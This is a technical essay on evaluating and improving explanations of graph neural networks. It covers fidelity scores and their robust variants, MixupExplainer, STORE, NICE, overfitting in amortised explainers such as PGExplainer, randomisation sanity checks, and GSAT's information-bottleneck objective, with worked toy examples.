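Fidelity+ measures how far the predicted probability falls when the explanation is removed, and Fidelity− measures how far it falls when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) interprets the first as a sign that the explanation is necessary for the prediction and the second as a sign that it is sufficient.

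In the triangle example, Fidelity− is 0 for the triangle and 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15 for the path, so the unused path gets the better score. Fidelity+ ranks the two correctly on this graph, with 0.46 for the triangle and 0 for the path. But it ranks an unused path above the triangle the network relied on in a smaller graph with 10 nodes and 10 edges, made up of a triangle with a branch hanging from each corner. Removing the triangle leaves 7 edges among the 10 nodes, a mean degree of 1.4. The quirk then raises the probability to 0.88, so Fidelity+ for the triangle is −0.15. Removing a two-edge path from one of the branches leaves the triangle intact and the mean degree at 1.6 or more, so the path scores 0.

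*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) proposes making much smaller changes to the graph. Its version of Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and its version of Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averaged over 50 random samples, so the network always received something close to the full graph. The extension sufficiency test, which is used on self-explainable networks, also keeps the explanation and varies the rest.

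In the triangle example, removing each of the triangle's edges with probability 0.1 breaks the triangle with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$, and the prediction falls by 0.46 whenever it breaks. Robust Fidelity+ is therefore about 0.125 for the triangle and 0 for the path. Robust Fidelity− is close to 0 for the triangle and about 0.125 for the path, because the random removals now apply to the triangle's edges when the path is scored. Both scores rank the triangle first, and robust Fidelity+ also does so on the 10-node graph.

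To test the scores on trained networks, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues took the planted motif as the correct explanation and altered it by removing up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the graph's other edges. They checked whether each fidelity score got worse as the edit distance from the motif grew. The table gives rank correlations with that distance for a GCN and, in one case, for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another standard design. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity+ and +1 for Fidelity−.

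| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The ordinary scores were nearly useless for the GCN on Tree-Cycles and MUTAG, which casts doubt on any ranking of explainers that relies on them, including rankings that favour self-explainable networks. But both scores did fairly well on BA-2Motifs, and ordinary Fidelity+ had a perfect correlation of −1 for the GIN on MUTAG.

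In the last row, every score ranks the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the reference order. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on Tree-Grid. If so, the network may not use the motif, and the reference answer may be wrong rather than the fidelity scores. The near-perfect correlations elsewhere are convincing only if those networks did use the motif.

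Robust fidelity assumes that the network is reliable near its training data and gradually less so further away. In the proof, the network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$, where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph and $\delta$ is small. With $\delta = 0.1$, they agree 79% of the time on a graph nine edges away. Because robust fidelity makes only small changes to a graph, it gives a weak signal when the evidence is redundant. If our 20-node graph had two separate triangles and the explanation included both, ordinary Fidelity+ would be 0.46 but the robust version only 0.03, because the prediction changes only if both triangles break. Neither version accounts for the explanation's size, so the whole graph, offered as its own explanation, gets a trivially optimal score. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues acknowledge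 that their method doesn't solve this.

A more ambitious approach is to rebuild a realistic graph around the explanation before running the network. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) does this with the front-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference for estimating an effect when a confounder is present:

$$P(Y \mid do(G_s)) = \sum_{G_s^*} P(G_s^* \mid G_s) \sum_{G_s'} P(Y \mid G_s^*, G_s')\, P(G_s')$$

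Here $G_s$ is the explanation and $G_s^*$ is a surrogate, a full graph that contains $G_s$ and is generated to resemble the data. The formula averages the network's predictions over the surrogates. The network would give every surrogate built around our triangle a probability of 0.73. If half the realistic graphs containing the path also have a triangle somewhere, the path would average 0.5.

The method assumes that the surrogates follow the distribution of the data, which can make the evaluation misleading when the data contain a shortcut. If nearly all houses in the training data are attached to trees, a good generator will add a tree back to any house it receives. A network that recognises only trees will then predict "house", and the evaluation will attribute the tree's effect to the house.

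### Matching hidden vectors and mixing graphs

Better scores help us judge explanations after the event, but the explainer's search can still go wrong. Zhao and colleagues add a term to the explainer's loss that penalises differences between the hidden vectors of the full and masked graphs. In outline,

$$\min_{G'} \; H_C\big(\hat{Y}, f(G')\big) + \lambda \, d\big(h(G), h(G')\big)$$

where $H_C$ is the cross-entropy between the original prediction and the new one, $h$ is the hidden vector, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The simplest version uses the plain distance between the vectors, and another compares their distances from a set of reference points, or anchors. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, add a version that models the vectors as a mixture of clusters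 and one that trains a neural network to estimate their mutual information.

Suppose the triangle network's hidden vector has one entry for "contains a triangle" and one for "is sparse". The full graph and the triangle alone both give (1, 0), while the path gives (0, 1), so even a modest penalty for differing from the full graph's vector removes the path's advantage. Here, the explainer benefits from using the network's internal representation.

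The method assumes that similar hidden vectors reflect similar reasons for a prediction. But a hidden vector may contain information that the final classifier does not use. If a third entry recorded the number of nodes, the penalty would push the explainer to keep extra nodes that had no effect on the prediction. Zhao and colleagues report that, with the method, several explainers gave more faithful and consistent explanations on real and artificial data.

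MixupExplainer leaves the hidden vectors alone and changes the graph on which the network makes its prediction. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that adding structure $G^\Delta$ to an explanation $G^*$ makes no difference to the ideal objective if the addition tells us nothing further about the label:

$$I(G^\Delta; Y \mid G^*) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; H(Y \mid G^*) = H(Y \mid G^*, G^\Delta)$$

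An explainer can add structure to an explanation to make the graph look normal. MixupExplainer picks another graph at random, removes the part marked as important, and joins the rest to the explanation with a few random edges. If the two graphs have the same set of nodes, the mixed mask is $M_a + (A_b - M_b)$, where $M_a$ is the mask for the graph being explained, and $M_b$ and $A_b$ are the second graph's mask and adjacency matrix. The explainer then learns a mask that makes the network's prediction for the mixed graph match its prediction for the original graph.

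In our example, the network would now receive the path with most of another graph attached. The mean degree would stay above 1.5, the quirk would stay inactive, and the network would score −1. This assumes the explainer has removed any triangle from the other graph, which it may not have done early in training. Zhang and colleagues consider it safe to assume that the added part is independent of the label, because they choose the other graph without looking at its label. That doesn't follow if the mask $M_b$ is wrong and leaves the other graph's motif in place. Their proof that mixing removes the shift also assumes that motifs and backgrounds occur independently. If houses nearly always occur with trees, mixing can attach a house to a ladder, producing a graph unlike those the network was trained on.

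The gains were nonetheless large on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured them with AUC, the probability that a random motif edge gets a higher weight than a random edge from elsewhere. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, mixing raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.660 to 0.869 and PGExplainer's from 0.679 to 0.920. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.539 to 0.612 for GNNExplainer and from 0.843 to 0.871 for PGExplainer. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer was already at 0.999 and didn't improve. The gains were larger on datasets where mixing brought the hidden vectors closer to those of the full graphs, which supports the view that the shift was responsible. AUC measures only agreement with the motif. Zhang and colleagues left out fidelity scores because the same shift distorts them.

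### Explaining a retrained copy

Chen and colleagues take the most drastic approach. They train a new network that can handle masked graphs and explain that one instead. Their method, STORE, first runs an ordinary explainer on the original network and selects a generous number of the highest-ranked edges. It then copies the training graphs, giving the selected edges random weights from a bell-shaped distribution with a high mean and all other edges weights from one with a lower mean. STORE trains a copy of the original network, called the surrogate, on both the ordinary and the weighted graphs, then runs the explainer on the surrogate. The cycle repeats up to about three times, with fewer edges selected each time.

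Chen and colleagues used a GCN to test STORE with five explainers on five datasets, and AUC rose in 23 of the 25 cases. That consistency is more persuasive than most of the individual gains. PGExplainer's average AUC on BA-2Motifs rose from 0.672 to 0.758, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.326 and 0.232, so the averages alone don't establish an improvement. Its rise on MUTAG, from 0.533 to 0.774, is clearer. STORE also improved PGExplainer's robust fidelity scores.

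An explanation of the surrogate may not explain the original network. Chen and colleagues prove that the two almost surely share an explanation if both are close to the best achievable accuracy and each graph has only one valid explanation, which must stay the same when the graph gains extra structure. Requiring a single explanation excludes the case that matters most here, where the two networks use different structures with almost equal accuracy. For example, when houses nearly always come with trees, the original network could use the tree and the surrogate the house.

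Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that something like this may have happened. On MUTAG, the original network often remained accurate when the explanation edges had low weights and the background edges had high ones. They infer that it may have been exploiting spurious background structure, and say that the surrogate focused better on the explanation after retraining. But if the original relied on the background, the higher AUC came from explaining a network that works differently from the original.

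An ablation supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues gave all edges random weights, regardless of what the explainer had selected, PGExplainer's AUC was 0.631 on BA-2Motifs and 0.513 on MUTAG, slightly below the figures without STORE. If unfamiliar weights were the whole problem, training on random ones should have helped. The noise may have disrupted learning, as they suggest, or STORE may work largely by teaching the surrogate to rely on the edges the explainer had already picked. They report that the surrogate preserves the original network's predictions and explanatory structure, but two networks can make the same predictions on ordinary graphs while using different parts of them.

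### Replacing messages with noise

Luo, Yin and colleagues keep the original network and attribute the problem to masking. A mask multiplies the message along an edge by a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which removes information but also makes the message shorter. If an edge carries 10% of a layer's total squared message length and gets a weight of 0.5, that total falls by at least 7.5%. Later layers then receive weaker inputs than they did in training, an effect the paper calls scale drift. In the experiments, this difference persisted or grew from layer to layer. A change in the prediction may therefore reflect the shorter messages rather than the loss of the edge's information.

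Their method, NICE, replaces the message $m$ with a blend of the message and random noise:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; \epsilon$$

The noise vector $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ but a random direction. Since the noise is as likely to point with the message as against it, the expected squared length stays at $\rho \lVert m \rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert m \rVert^2 = \lVert m \rVert^2$. NICE searches for the smallest amount of restoration that reliably recovers the original prediction over 16 noise samples. It then scores each edge by how much its restoration contributed between pure noise and that point.

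On eight molecular benchmarks with a GIN, NICE beat the strongest competing explainer by an average of 7.57% in AUC and 8.67% in recall. Its AUC lead was small on Mutagenicity (87.1 out of 100, against 85.6 for PGExplainer) and large on Rings-Max (84.2, against 70.7 for the next best method). NICE also preserved the network's predictions better when it could keep only a few edges, which is more direct evidence of faithfulness than agreement with annotated edges.

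Noise hides the information in a message only if it lies in the message's direction and not its length. A network that counts edges could still detect that a scrambled message had arrived, so noise might fail to hide what the network used. The comparison of correct and random masks gives some reason for concern. On Rings-Count, using noise instead of masking reduced the loss of support for the prediction from 0.57 to 0.02 for the correct explanation, but also from 0.59 to 0.04 for a random one. Noise clearly disturbs the network less, but on Rings-Max it didn't distinguish the annotated edges from random ones, whereas masking did. The losses with noise there were 0.14 for the correct explanation and 0.13 for a random one.

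## Can a trained explainer learn patterns of its own?

A frozen network's odd response to masked graphs can mislead any explainer that relies on masks. Amortised explainers, which are trained networks that explain a new graph in one pass, may also introduce errors of their own. PGExplainer and GraphMask train small networks on many graphs, and these networks could learn regularities in the graphs that the frozen network does not use in its predictions.

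### Training the predictor first

Miao, Liu and Li make this criticism in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, the GSAT paper. They describe post-hoc explanation as two optimisations in sequence. With $f_\theta$ for the predictor, $e_\phi$ for the extractor that picks the subgraph, and $Y$ for the true label, the two steps are

$$\tilde{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} I(f_\theta(G); Y), \qquad \tilde{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} I(f_{\tilde{\theta}}(G_S); Y), \quad G_S = e_\phi(G) \in \Omega$$

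where $\Omega$ is the set of subgraphs that satisfy some constraint, such as a limit on size. The first step trains the predictor on whole graphs. The second freezes it and looks for the extractor whose subgraphs lose as little information about the label as possible. Miao and colleagues call this a single-step projection, because the procedure moves once from the unconstrained network to a version that predicts from small subgraphs. The predictor never adapts to the subgraphs it now receives.

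Miao and colleagues expect this to go wrong in two ways. One is the distribution shift between whole graphs and subgraphs, which they blame for GNNExplainer's persistently high training loss and poor explanations on BA-2Motifs. The other is overfitting. Optimising the extractor further lowers the loss, but the extractor may then select features that separate the labels only in the training data. They cite earlier work by Suresh and others, which found that features irrelevant to the label can be enough to identify every graph in a training set. An extractor that can tell the graphs apart could, in principle, memorise what to select for each one.

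Miao and colleagues call all post-hoc methods "suboptimal", but they judge explanations against the subgraph that best predicts the true label, which may not be the one the network used. An explanation can therefore be suboptimal by their standard and still describe the network correctly. Overfitting is a more serious problem, because an explainer that has memorised accidental patterns in its training graphs is wrong about both the cause of the label and the network.

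### Good explanations that disappear

To test for overfitting, Miao and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and gave the post-hoc explainers a separately trained network each time. The networks were about 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs and about 90% accurate on MUTAG. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask selected good explanations in the first 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), while their training loss was still high. After about 10 epochs, the loss fell and the explanations became much worse.

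"Good" here means that the explainer gave high weights to the NO₂ and NH₂ groups that chemists know to be mutagenic. This made the early explanations plausible, but there is reason to doubt that they were faithful. The loss was still high, which means that the network didn't yet give the target answers when it was run on the masked graphs. By the objective it was trained on, the explainer had not yet found the parts of the graph that the network needed. As training continued, the loss fell, but the explanations matched the chemistry less well.

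Overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would a network that relied partly on other features of the molecules. In that case, the later explanations might be more faithful. The network is wrong about one molecule in ten, so it has presumably not learned the chemists' rule exactly. The explainers may also have found fragments that the network responds to strangely, like the two-edge path in the last section.

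Researchers usually identify overfitting by comparing the loss on training graphs with the loss on held-out graphs. The experiment tracked training loss and agreement with the chemical groups, and neither is a substitute for the loss on new graphs. It didn't score the explanations on new molecules either. Miao and colleagues split all of MUTAG into 80% for training and 20% for validation, then scored explanations on the mutagenic molecules in it that contain NO₂ or NH₂. A chance pattern would be a bad explanation on the training molecules too, so this doesn't contradict their account, but the experiment did not test whether the explainers' choices carried over to new molecules.

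The decline also affects the main comparison, because Miao and colleagues scored the post-hoc explainers at their last epoch and GSAT at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The post-hoc scores on MUTAG therefore include all of the late decline. PGExplainer's AUC was 0.609 (standard deviation 0.171), compared with the 0.873 that Luo and colleagues had originally published. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to the original figure having come from a selected pre-trained network. The length of training may also matter, since Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer for 30 epochs, and the default in the GSAT experiments was 100 for these datasets.

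Miao and colleagues suspect that the original papers recommended short training for this reason, and they object that nobody can choose a stopping point in practice without knowing the correct explanation. But a user can detect overfitting without knowing it, because PGExplainer's loss requires only the network's predictions. The user can compute the loss on held-out graphs and stop training when it begins to rise. This would not detect an explainer that exploits a quirk of the network, because the network has the same quirk on new graphs.

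### How irrelevant patterns match by chance

Suppose we have 100 graphs, half labelled "house" and half "ring", and 1,000 yes-or-no patterns. Each pattern is present in a graph with probability one half, independently of the label and everything else. Any one pattern will agree with the label on about 50 graphs. The chance that it agrees on at least 65 is 0.0018, but among 1,000 patterns we should expect about two that do. On new graphs, those two will agree with the label about half the time, like all the others.

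More data soon removes this problem for a fixed set of patterns. With 1,000 graphs, the best of the 1,000 patterns would typically match the label on about 55% of them, and with the 3,470 or so molecules in 80% of MUTAG, on about 53%, if the classes were balanced. But a trained explainer isn't limited to fixed patterns. The small network in Luo and colleagues' graph-classification experiments had 40 inputs and 64 hidden units, or about 2,700 adjustable numbers, which let it combine many weak regularities into a stronger one.

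A pattern that matches the labels by chance is not enough to produce a bad explanation, because PGExplainer only chooses edges and the frozen network makes the prediction. Suppose one such pattern is a fork, three edges that meet at a node in the base graph, and that it appears in 32 of the 50 house graphs and 17 of the 50 ring graphs. Its presence or absence then matches the label on 65 graphs, the 32 house graphs with a fork and the 33 ring graphs without one. If the frozen network ignores forks, keeping one does not reduce the loss and adds to the size penalty, so training will remove the fork from the mask.

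Keeping the fork can help the explainer only if the network responds to it in a masked graph. Suppose the network predicts "house" whenever it receives a fork and little else. Keeping forks then helps on 32 training graphs and hurts on 17, so the explainer may learn to keep them. If forks don't affect the network's predictions on full graphs, an explainer that keeps them is reporting unused structure. On new graphs, keeping the fork will help about as often as it hurts. Even on the training graphs, keeping the house would work better, unless it requires too many edges or the network responds poorly to a house on its own. This kind of overfitting therefore depends on the distribution shift described in the last section.

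### True labels or the network's own answers

GSAT's equations describe an explainer trained to recover the true label $Y$, but neither amortised explainer in the experiment was designed that way. Luo et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. both fit their explainers to the network's original outputs. PGExplainer's published algorithm lists the true labels as an input, but its loss never uses them.

The difference matters whenever the network is wrong. For example, the network might give a mutagenic molecule only a 0.2 probability of being mutagenic. The table compares the loss, excluding any size penalty, for the full graph and for a mask that raises this probability to 0.9.

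| What the explainer is fitted to | Loss for the full graph (0.2) | Loss for the mask (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The true label | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| The network's own output | 0.50 | 1.86 |

If a network wrongly classifies a molecule as harmless, an explainer fitted to the true label does far better with a mask that reverses the prediction. That mask can't explain why the network classified the molecule as harmless. An explainer fitted to the network's output does best with a mask that reproduces the mistake.

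The choice of target also affects how much an explainer can overfit. For an explainer fitted to the network's outputs, keeping every edge already gives the lowest possible prediction loss, and only the size penalty favors any other selection. An explainer fitted to the true labels can lower its loss further by selecting edges that happen to correct the network's errors, which on MUTAG affect about one molecule in ten. If the GSAT experiment followed its equations literally, some of the late decline could come from this and would be weak evidence about PGExplainer as Luo and colleagues designed it. On BA-2Motifs, the choice of target makes little difference because the networks were almost always right.

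Users can easily train the explainer on the wrong targets. The usage example on the *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* page of PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, sets the explanation type to "phenomenon", which means explaining the outcome in the data instead of the model's own prediction. The user supplies the targets, so someone who wants a faithful explanation needs to pass in the network's outputs, not the dataset's labels.

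### Evidence that sharing parameters helps

Schlichtkrull and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about overfitting. They regard the hindsight bias in their coloured-edge test as a form of overfitting, and it affected the explainers fitted to one graph at a time but not the amortised GraphMask.

Both groups can be right, because they use "overfitting" differently. A mask fitted to one graph has a free weight for every edge, so it can select any fragment that gives the right output. A shared explainer is much less flexible on each graph, but it can learn a rule that works only on its training set. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested GraphMask under favourable conditions, with randomly generated examples and a network that made no mistakes, whereas MUTAG has a limited number of molecules and the networks made errors.

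Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on 1 to 30 graphs or nodes and scored its explanations of others outside the training set. With more training graphs or nodes, the scores rose and varied less between runs. We would expect this if chance patterns were a danger mainly in small training sets. However, the scores measured agreement with the planted motif. Luo and colleagues also tuned the settings on a validation set, which a user without known explanations could not do in the same way.

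If an explainer had mostly learned accidents of its own training, we would also expect different training runs on the same network to disagree. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask five times on each of their language networks and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the question-answering network and 0.74 and 0.79 for the two networks that identify the roles of words. This agreement is fairly strong, but all five runs could have learned the same accident from the same data.

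The variation in the GSAT experiment is harder to interpret, because both the network and the explainer changed with each seed. Two networks with the same accuracy may use different parts of a molecule, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations. Miao and colleagues instead treat the large variation as a weakness of post-hoc methods, which they say are highly sensitive to the pre-trained network.

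### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a well-known test of whether an explainer is sensitive to the network it explains. The model-randomisation test was designed for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. It runs the explainer on a trained network, then on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and compares the results. The random network has learned nothing, so an explainer that gives much the same explanation for both isn't describing what the trained one learned.

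Some popular methods failed badly. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same image however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and its output resembled that of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network. Plain gradients passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the rank correlation with the original explanation fell to zero almost at once when positive and negative signs were taken into account, so looking at the pictures was a poor way to tell whether an explanation depended on the network.

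*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) presents X-StrGNN, an amortised explainer for a frozen network called StrGNN, which flags suspicious edges in a graph that changes over time. X-StrGNN works much like PGExplainer. It reads StrGNN's internal vectors, scores the surrounding edges, and trains to reproduce StrGNN's predictions. When Nekka and colleagues replaced StrGNN's weights with random ones, the new importance rankings still correlated with the old ones (0.272 ± 0.061).

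A correlation of this size is weak but not negligible. If an explainer ranked six edges 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for the trained network and 3, 5, 1, 2, 6, 4 for the random one, the correlation would be 0.26. Nekka and colleagues say they expected some correlation, because X-StrGNN keeps its trained weights when StrGNN's are randomized. It therefore still produces structured rankings from vectors that no longer mean anything.

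This is direct evidence that part of an amortised explainer's output can remain after the network loses everything it learned. That part may still have been accurate for the trained network, since X-StrGNN's weights came from fitting that network and may preserve accurate information about it. The similarity could also come from the learned code X-StrGNN receives for each edge's time step, which does not depend on StrGNN's weights, or from the shape of the graph, which even a random GNN's vectors reflect. Retraining the explainer on the random network would help to separate these causes, because any similarity that remained could not come from what the explainer had learned about the trained network. The result comes from only three seeds, one detector and one dataset of messages between users.

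An explainer fitted to one graph at a time, such as GNNExplainer, has no trained weights to keep, so if we randomise the network and run the explainer again, it optimises a new mask against the random network. Nekka and colleagues say that the rankings of such methods collapse in this test, but they give no figure. They advise comparing results only between explainers of the same type. Passing the test would not show that GNNExplainer is faithful, because its answer would also change if it were merely exploiting each network's odd responses to fragments.

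Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that an explainer can learn patterns of its own. They trained a version of X-StrGNN only to find edges that were sufficient for the prediction, without requiring that removing those edges change it. They then measured stability, which is the correlation between rankings before and after a small change to the input, and a combined fidelity score based on removing the explanation and on keeping only the explanation.

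| Explainer for StrGNN | Stability | Combined fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0.002 | 0.201 |
| Mask fitted to one case at a time | 0.538 | 0.383 |
| Amortised, sufficiency only | 0.863 | 0.209 |
| Amortised, full training | 0.913 | 0.286 |

The sufficiency-only version ranked edges very consistently, but its rankings were hardly better than random at identifying what affected StrGNN's prediction. A shared network can evidently learn a stable way to rank edges that has little to do with the network it is supposed to explain. Full training raised the average fidelity, but the standard deviation of 0.078 is nearly as large as the difference between that average and the score for random rankings. These scores also depend on how StrGNN responds to masked graphs, as Nekka and colleagues acknowledge, so the measurement may account for some of the apparent failure.

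The randomisation test is also limited because its results depend on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. The paper used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to recognise different objects in them, such as the shape or the digit. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed tests of this sort. A similar test for graphs could attach houses and rings to trees and ladders in every combination, then train one network to recognise the motif and another to recognise the base. If an amortised explainer, fitted separately to each network, highlighted the house for both, it would be reporting structure that the base-recognising network had no reason to use.

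## How do self-explainable networks tie the explanation to the prediction?

PGExplainer trains a small network to pick edges that explain a fixed classifier's predictions. GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention) also uses a small network to turn node vectors into a probability of keeping each edge, but it trains the classifier too. GSAT randomly samples which edges to keep using these probabilities, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the resulting graph. Because the classifier trains on graphs with edges removed, it largely avoids the distribution shift that can mislead a post-hoc explainer.

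To stop the extractor from simply keeping every edge, GSAT limits how much information it passes on, rather than how many edges.

### The information bottleneck

Let $S$ be the subgraph that the extractor passes on, $G$ the whole graph and $Y$ the label. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* takes its objective from the information bottleneck, a training goal that keeps information about the label while limiting information about the whole input:

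$$\max_{S} \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(S;G)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the minimum information about the label that each extra bit about the graph must add. At $\beta = 0.5$, the minimum is half a bit. Miao and colleagues prefer this to a size limit because the relevant part of a graph can vary greatly in size. For example, the groups of atoms that make a molecule insoluble in water range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉, which has 19 atoms.

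Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so GSAT replaces each with a bound. For $I(S;Y)$, the classifier's own probability $P_\theta(Y \mid S)$ stands in for the true one:

$$I(S;Y) = \mathbb{E}[\log P_\theta(Y \mid S)] + H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(Y \mid S)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y \mid S))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log P_\theta(Y \mid S)] + H(Y)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so dropping this term gives a lower bound. $H(Y)$ is fixed by the data, so the only way to raise the bound is to reduce the classifier's ordinary prediction loss.

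For $I(S;G)$, the difficult part is $P(S)$, the overall frequency of each subgraph. GSAT substitutes a simple distribution $Q(S)$, called the prior:

$$I(S;G) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(S))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(P(S)\,\|\,Q(S)) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(S))\big]$$

Here $P_\phi(S \mid G)$ is the extractor's distribution over subgraphs. Putting the two bounds together gives the loss that GSAT minimises:

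$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \; -\mathbb{E}[\log P_\theta(Y \mid S)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(S))\big]$$

The extractor keeps edge $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other edges. This is Bernoulli sampling, the equivalent of tossing a weighted coin for each edge. The prior tosses the same coin for every pair of nodes, with a keep-rate of $r$. The divergence then becomes a sum over the graph's edges,

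$$\sum_i \Big[(1-p_i)\ln\tfrac{1-p_i}{1-r} \;+\; p_i\ln\tfrac{p_i}{r}\Big]$$

plus a constant that training cannot change. The default for $r$ is 0.7, though Miao and colleagues used 0.5 on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. They set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, so the penalty is an average over edges.

With $r = 0.7$, GSAT's penalty for an edge is 0 if the extractor keeps it 70% of the time, 0.36 if it always keeps it, and 1.20 if it always drops it. The total penalty is therefore lowest when the extractor keeps every edge 70% of the time, whereas PGExplainer's size penalty is lowest when no edges remain.

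### Why random dropping produces an explanation

Suppose houses and rings are equally common, and the extractor always keeps every edge of the motif except the beam of the house, which it keeps 70% of the time. A house without its beam is a ring. When the classifier receives a ring, the best probability it can give "ring" is 1/1.3, or 0.77, and its average loss is 0.35. If the extractor always keeps the beam, this loss falls to zero, while the penalty on a house graph with 25 edges rises by only 0.014. Training will therefore push the probability of keeping the beam towards 1.

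If the classifier doesn't need an edge in the base graph, keeping that edge more often brings no benefit, and the penalty pulls its probability back to 0.7. After training, users rank the edges by probability and take the top ones as the explanation.

An earlier network, IB-subgraph, used the same objective without random dropping, so the graph fully determines the subgraph. $I(S;G)$ then equals the entropy $H(S)$, which the network tends to reduce by choosing small subgraphs. GSAT instead reduces $I(S;G) = H(S) - H(S \mid G)$ mainly by making the choice of edges more random, which increases $H(S \mid G)$. GSAT is also much faster. Miao and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for 100 epochs on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, compared with about 150 hours for IB-subgraph.

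During training, GSAT's classifier also receives about 70% of the edges that the explanation leaves out. A tree that has lost three edges in ten may still be recognisable as a tree, and the trainable part of the penalty is zero when the tree's edges are kept at this rate. The classifier could therefore use the tree without increasing the penalty, and the edge probabilities would show little sign of it. The exact bottleneck objective would penalise the use of this information, but in the bound that penalty is part of the constant, which training cannot change.

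### What the theorem proves

Miao and colleagues claim that GSAT provably removes spurious correlations under certain assumptions. Their Theorem 4.1 supposes that every graph contains a subgraph $S^*$ that determines the label through

$$Y = f(S^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is an invertible function and $\varepsilon$ is random noise independent of $G$. The theorem states that $S = S^*$ then maximises $I(S;Y) - \beta I(S;G)$ for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as

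$$(1-\beta)\, I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\, I(G;Y \mid S) - \beta\, I(G;S \mid Y)$$

The extractor cannot change $I(G;Y)$. The term $I(G;Y \mid S)$ is the information about the label that $S$ misses, and $I(G;S \mid Y)$ is the information about the graph that $S$ carries beyond the label. Neither can be negative, so a subgraph that makes both zero must be an optimum. According to the proof, $S^*$ makes both zero.

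We can check this with three equally likely classes, each with its own motif. The background also comes in three types, and it matches the class 90% of the time and each of the other two classes 5% of the time. If each part carries no information except its type, the motif carries $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits about the label. Knowing the background leaves 0.569 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the background carries 1.016 bits.

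| What the extractor passes on | $I(S;Y)$ | $I(S;G)$ | Score at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.79 |
| Background | 1.016 | 1.585 | 0.22 |
| Both | 1.585 | 2.154 | 0.51 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The motif clearly scores highest. With $\beta = 0$, it would only tie with the whole graph, because only the bottleneck penalizes including the background. But if the background matched the class 100% of the time, it would also score 0.79, and the objective would not favor the motif over the background.

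The theorem still holds in that case, because it proves only that the causal subgraph is an optimum, not that it is the only one. Any subgraph that carries the label and nothing else does equally well, including an uninformative one that the extractor uses to encode the label.

The assumption that $f$ is invertible is also restrictive because it requires each label to have a single cause. The solubility example violates it, since chlorine and C₁₀H₉ both make a molecule insoluble. Suppose half the molecules are soluble because of an OH group, a quarter are insoluble because of chlorine, and a quarter are insoluble because of C₁₀H₉. The relevant group then carries 1 bit of information about the label and 1.5 bits about the graph, so passing it on scores $1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$ at $\beta = 0.5$. A two-type background that matched the label 97% of the time would score 0.31, which is higher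 than the score for the true cause.

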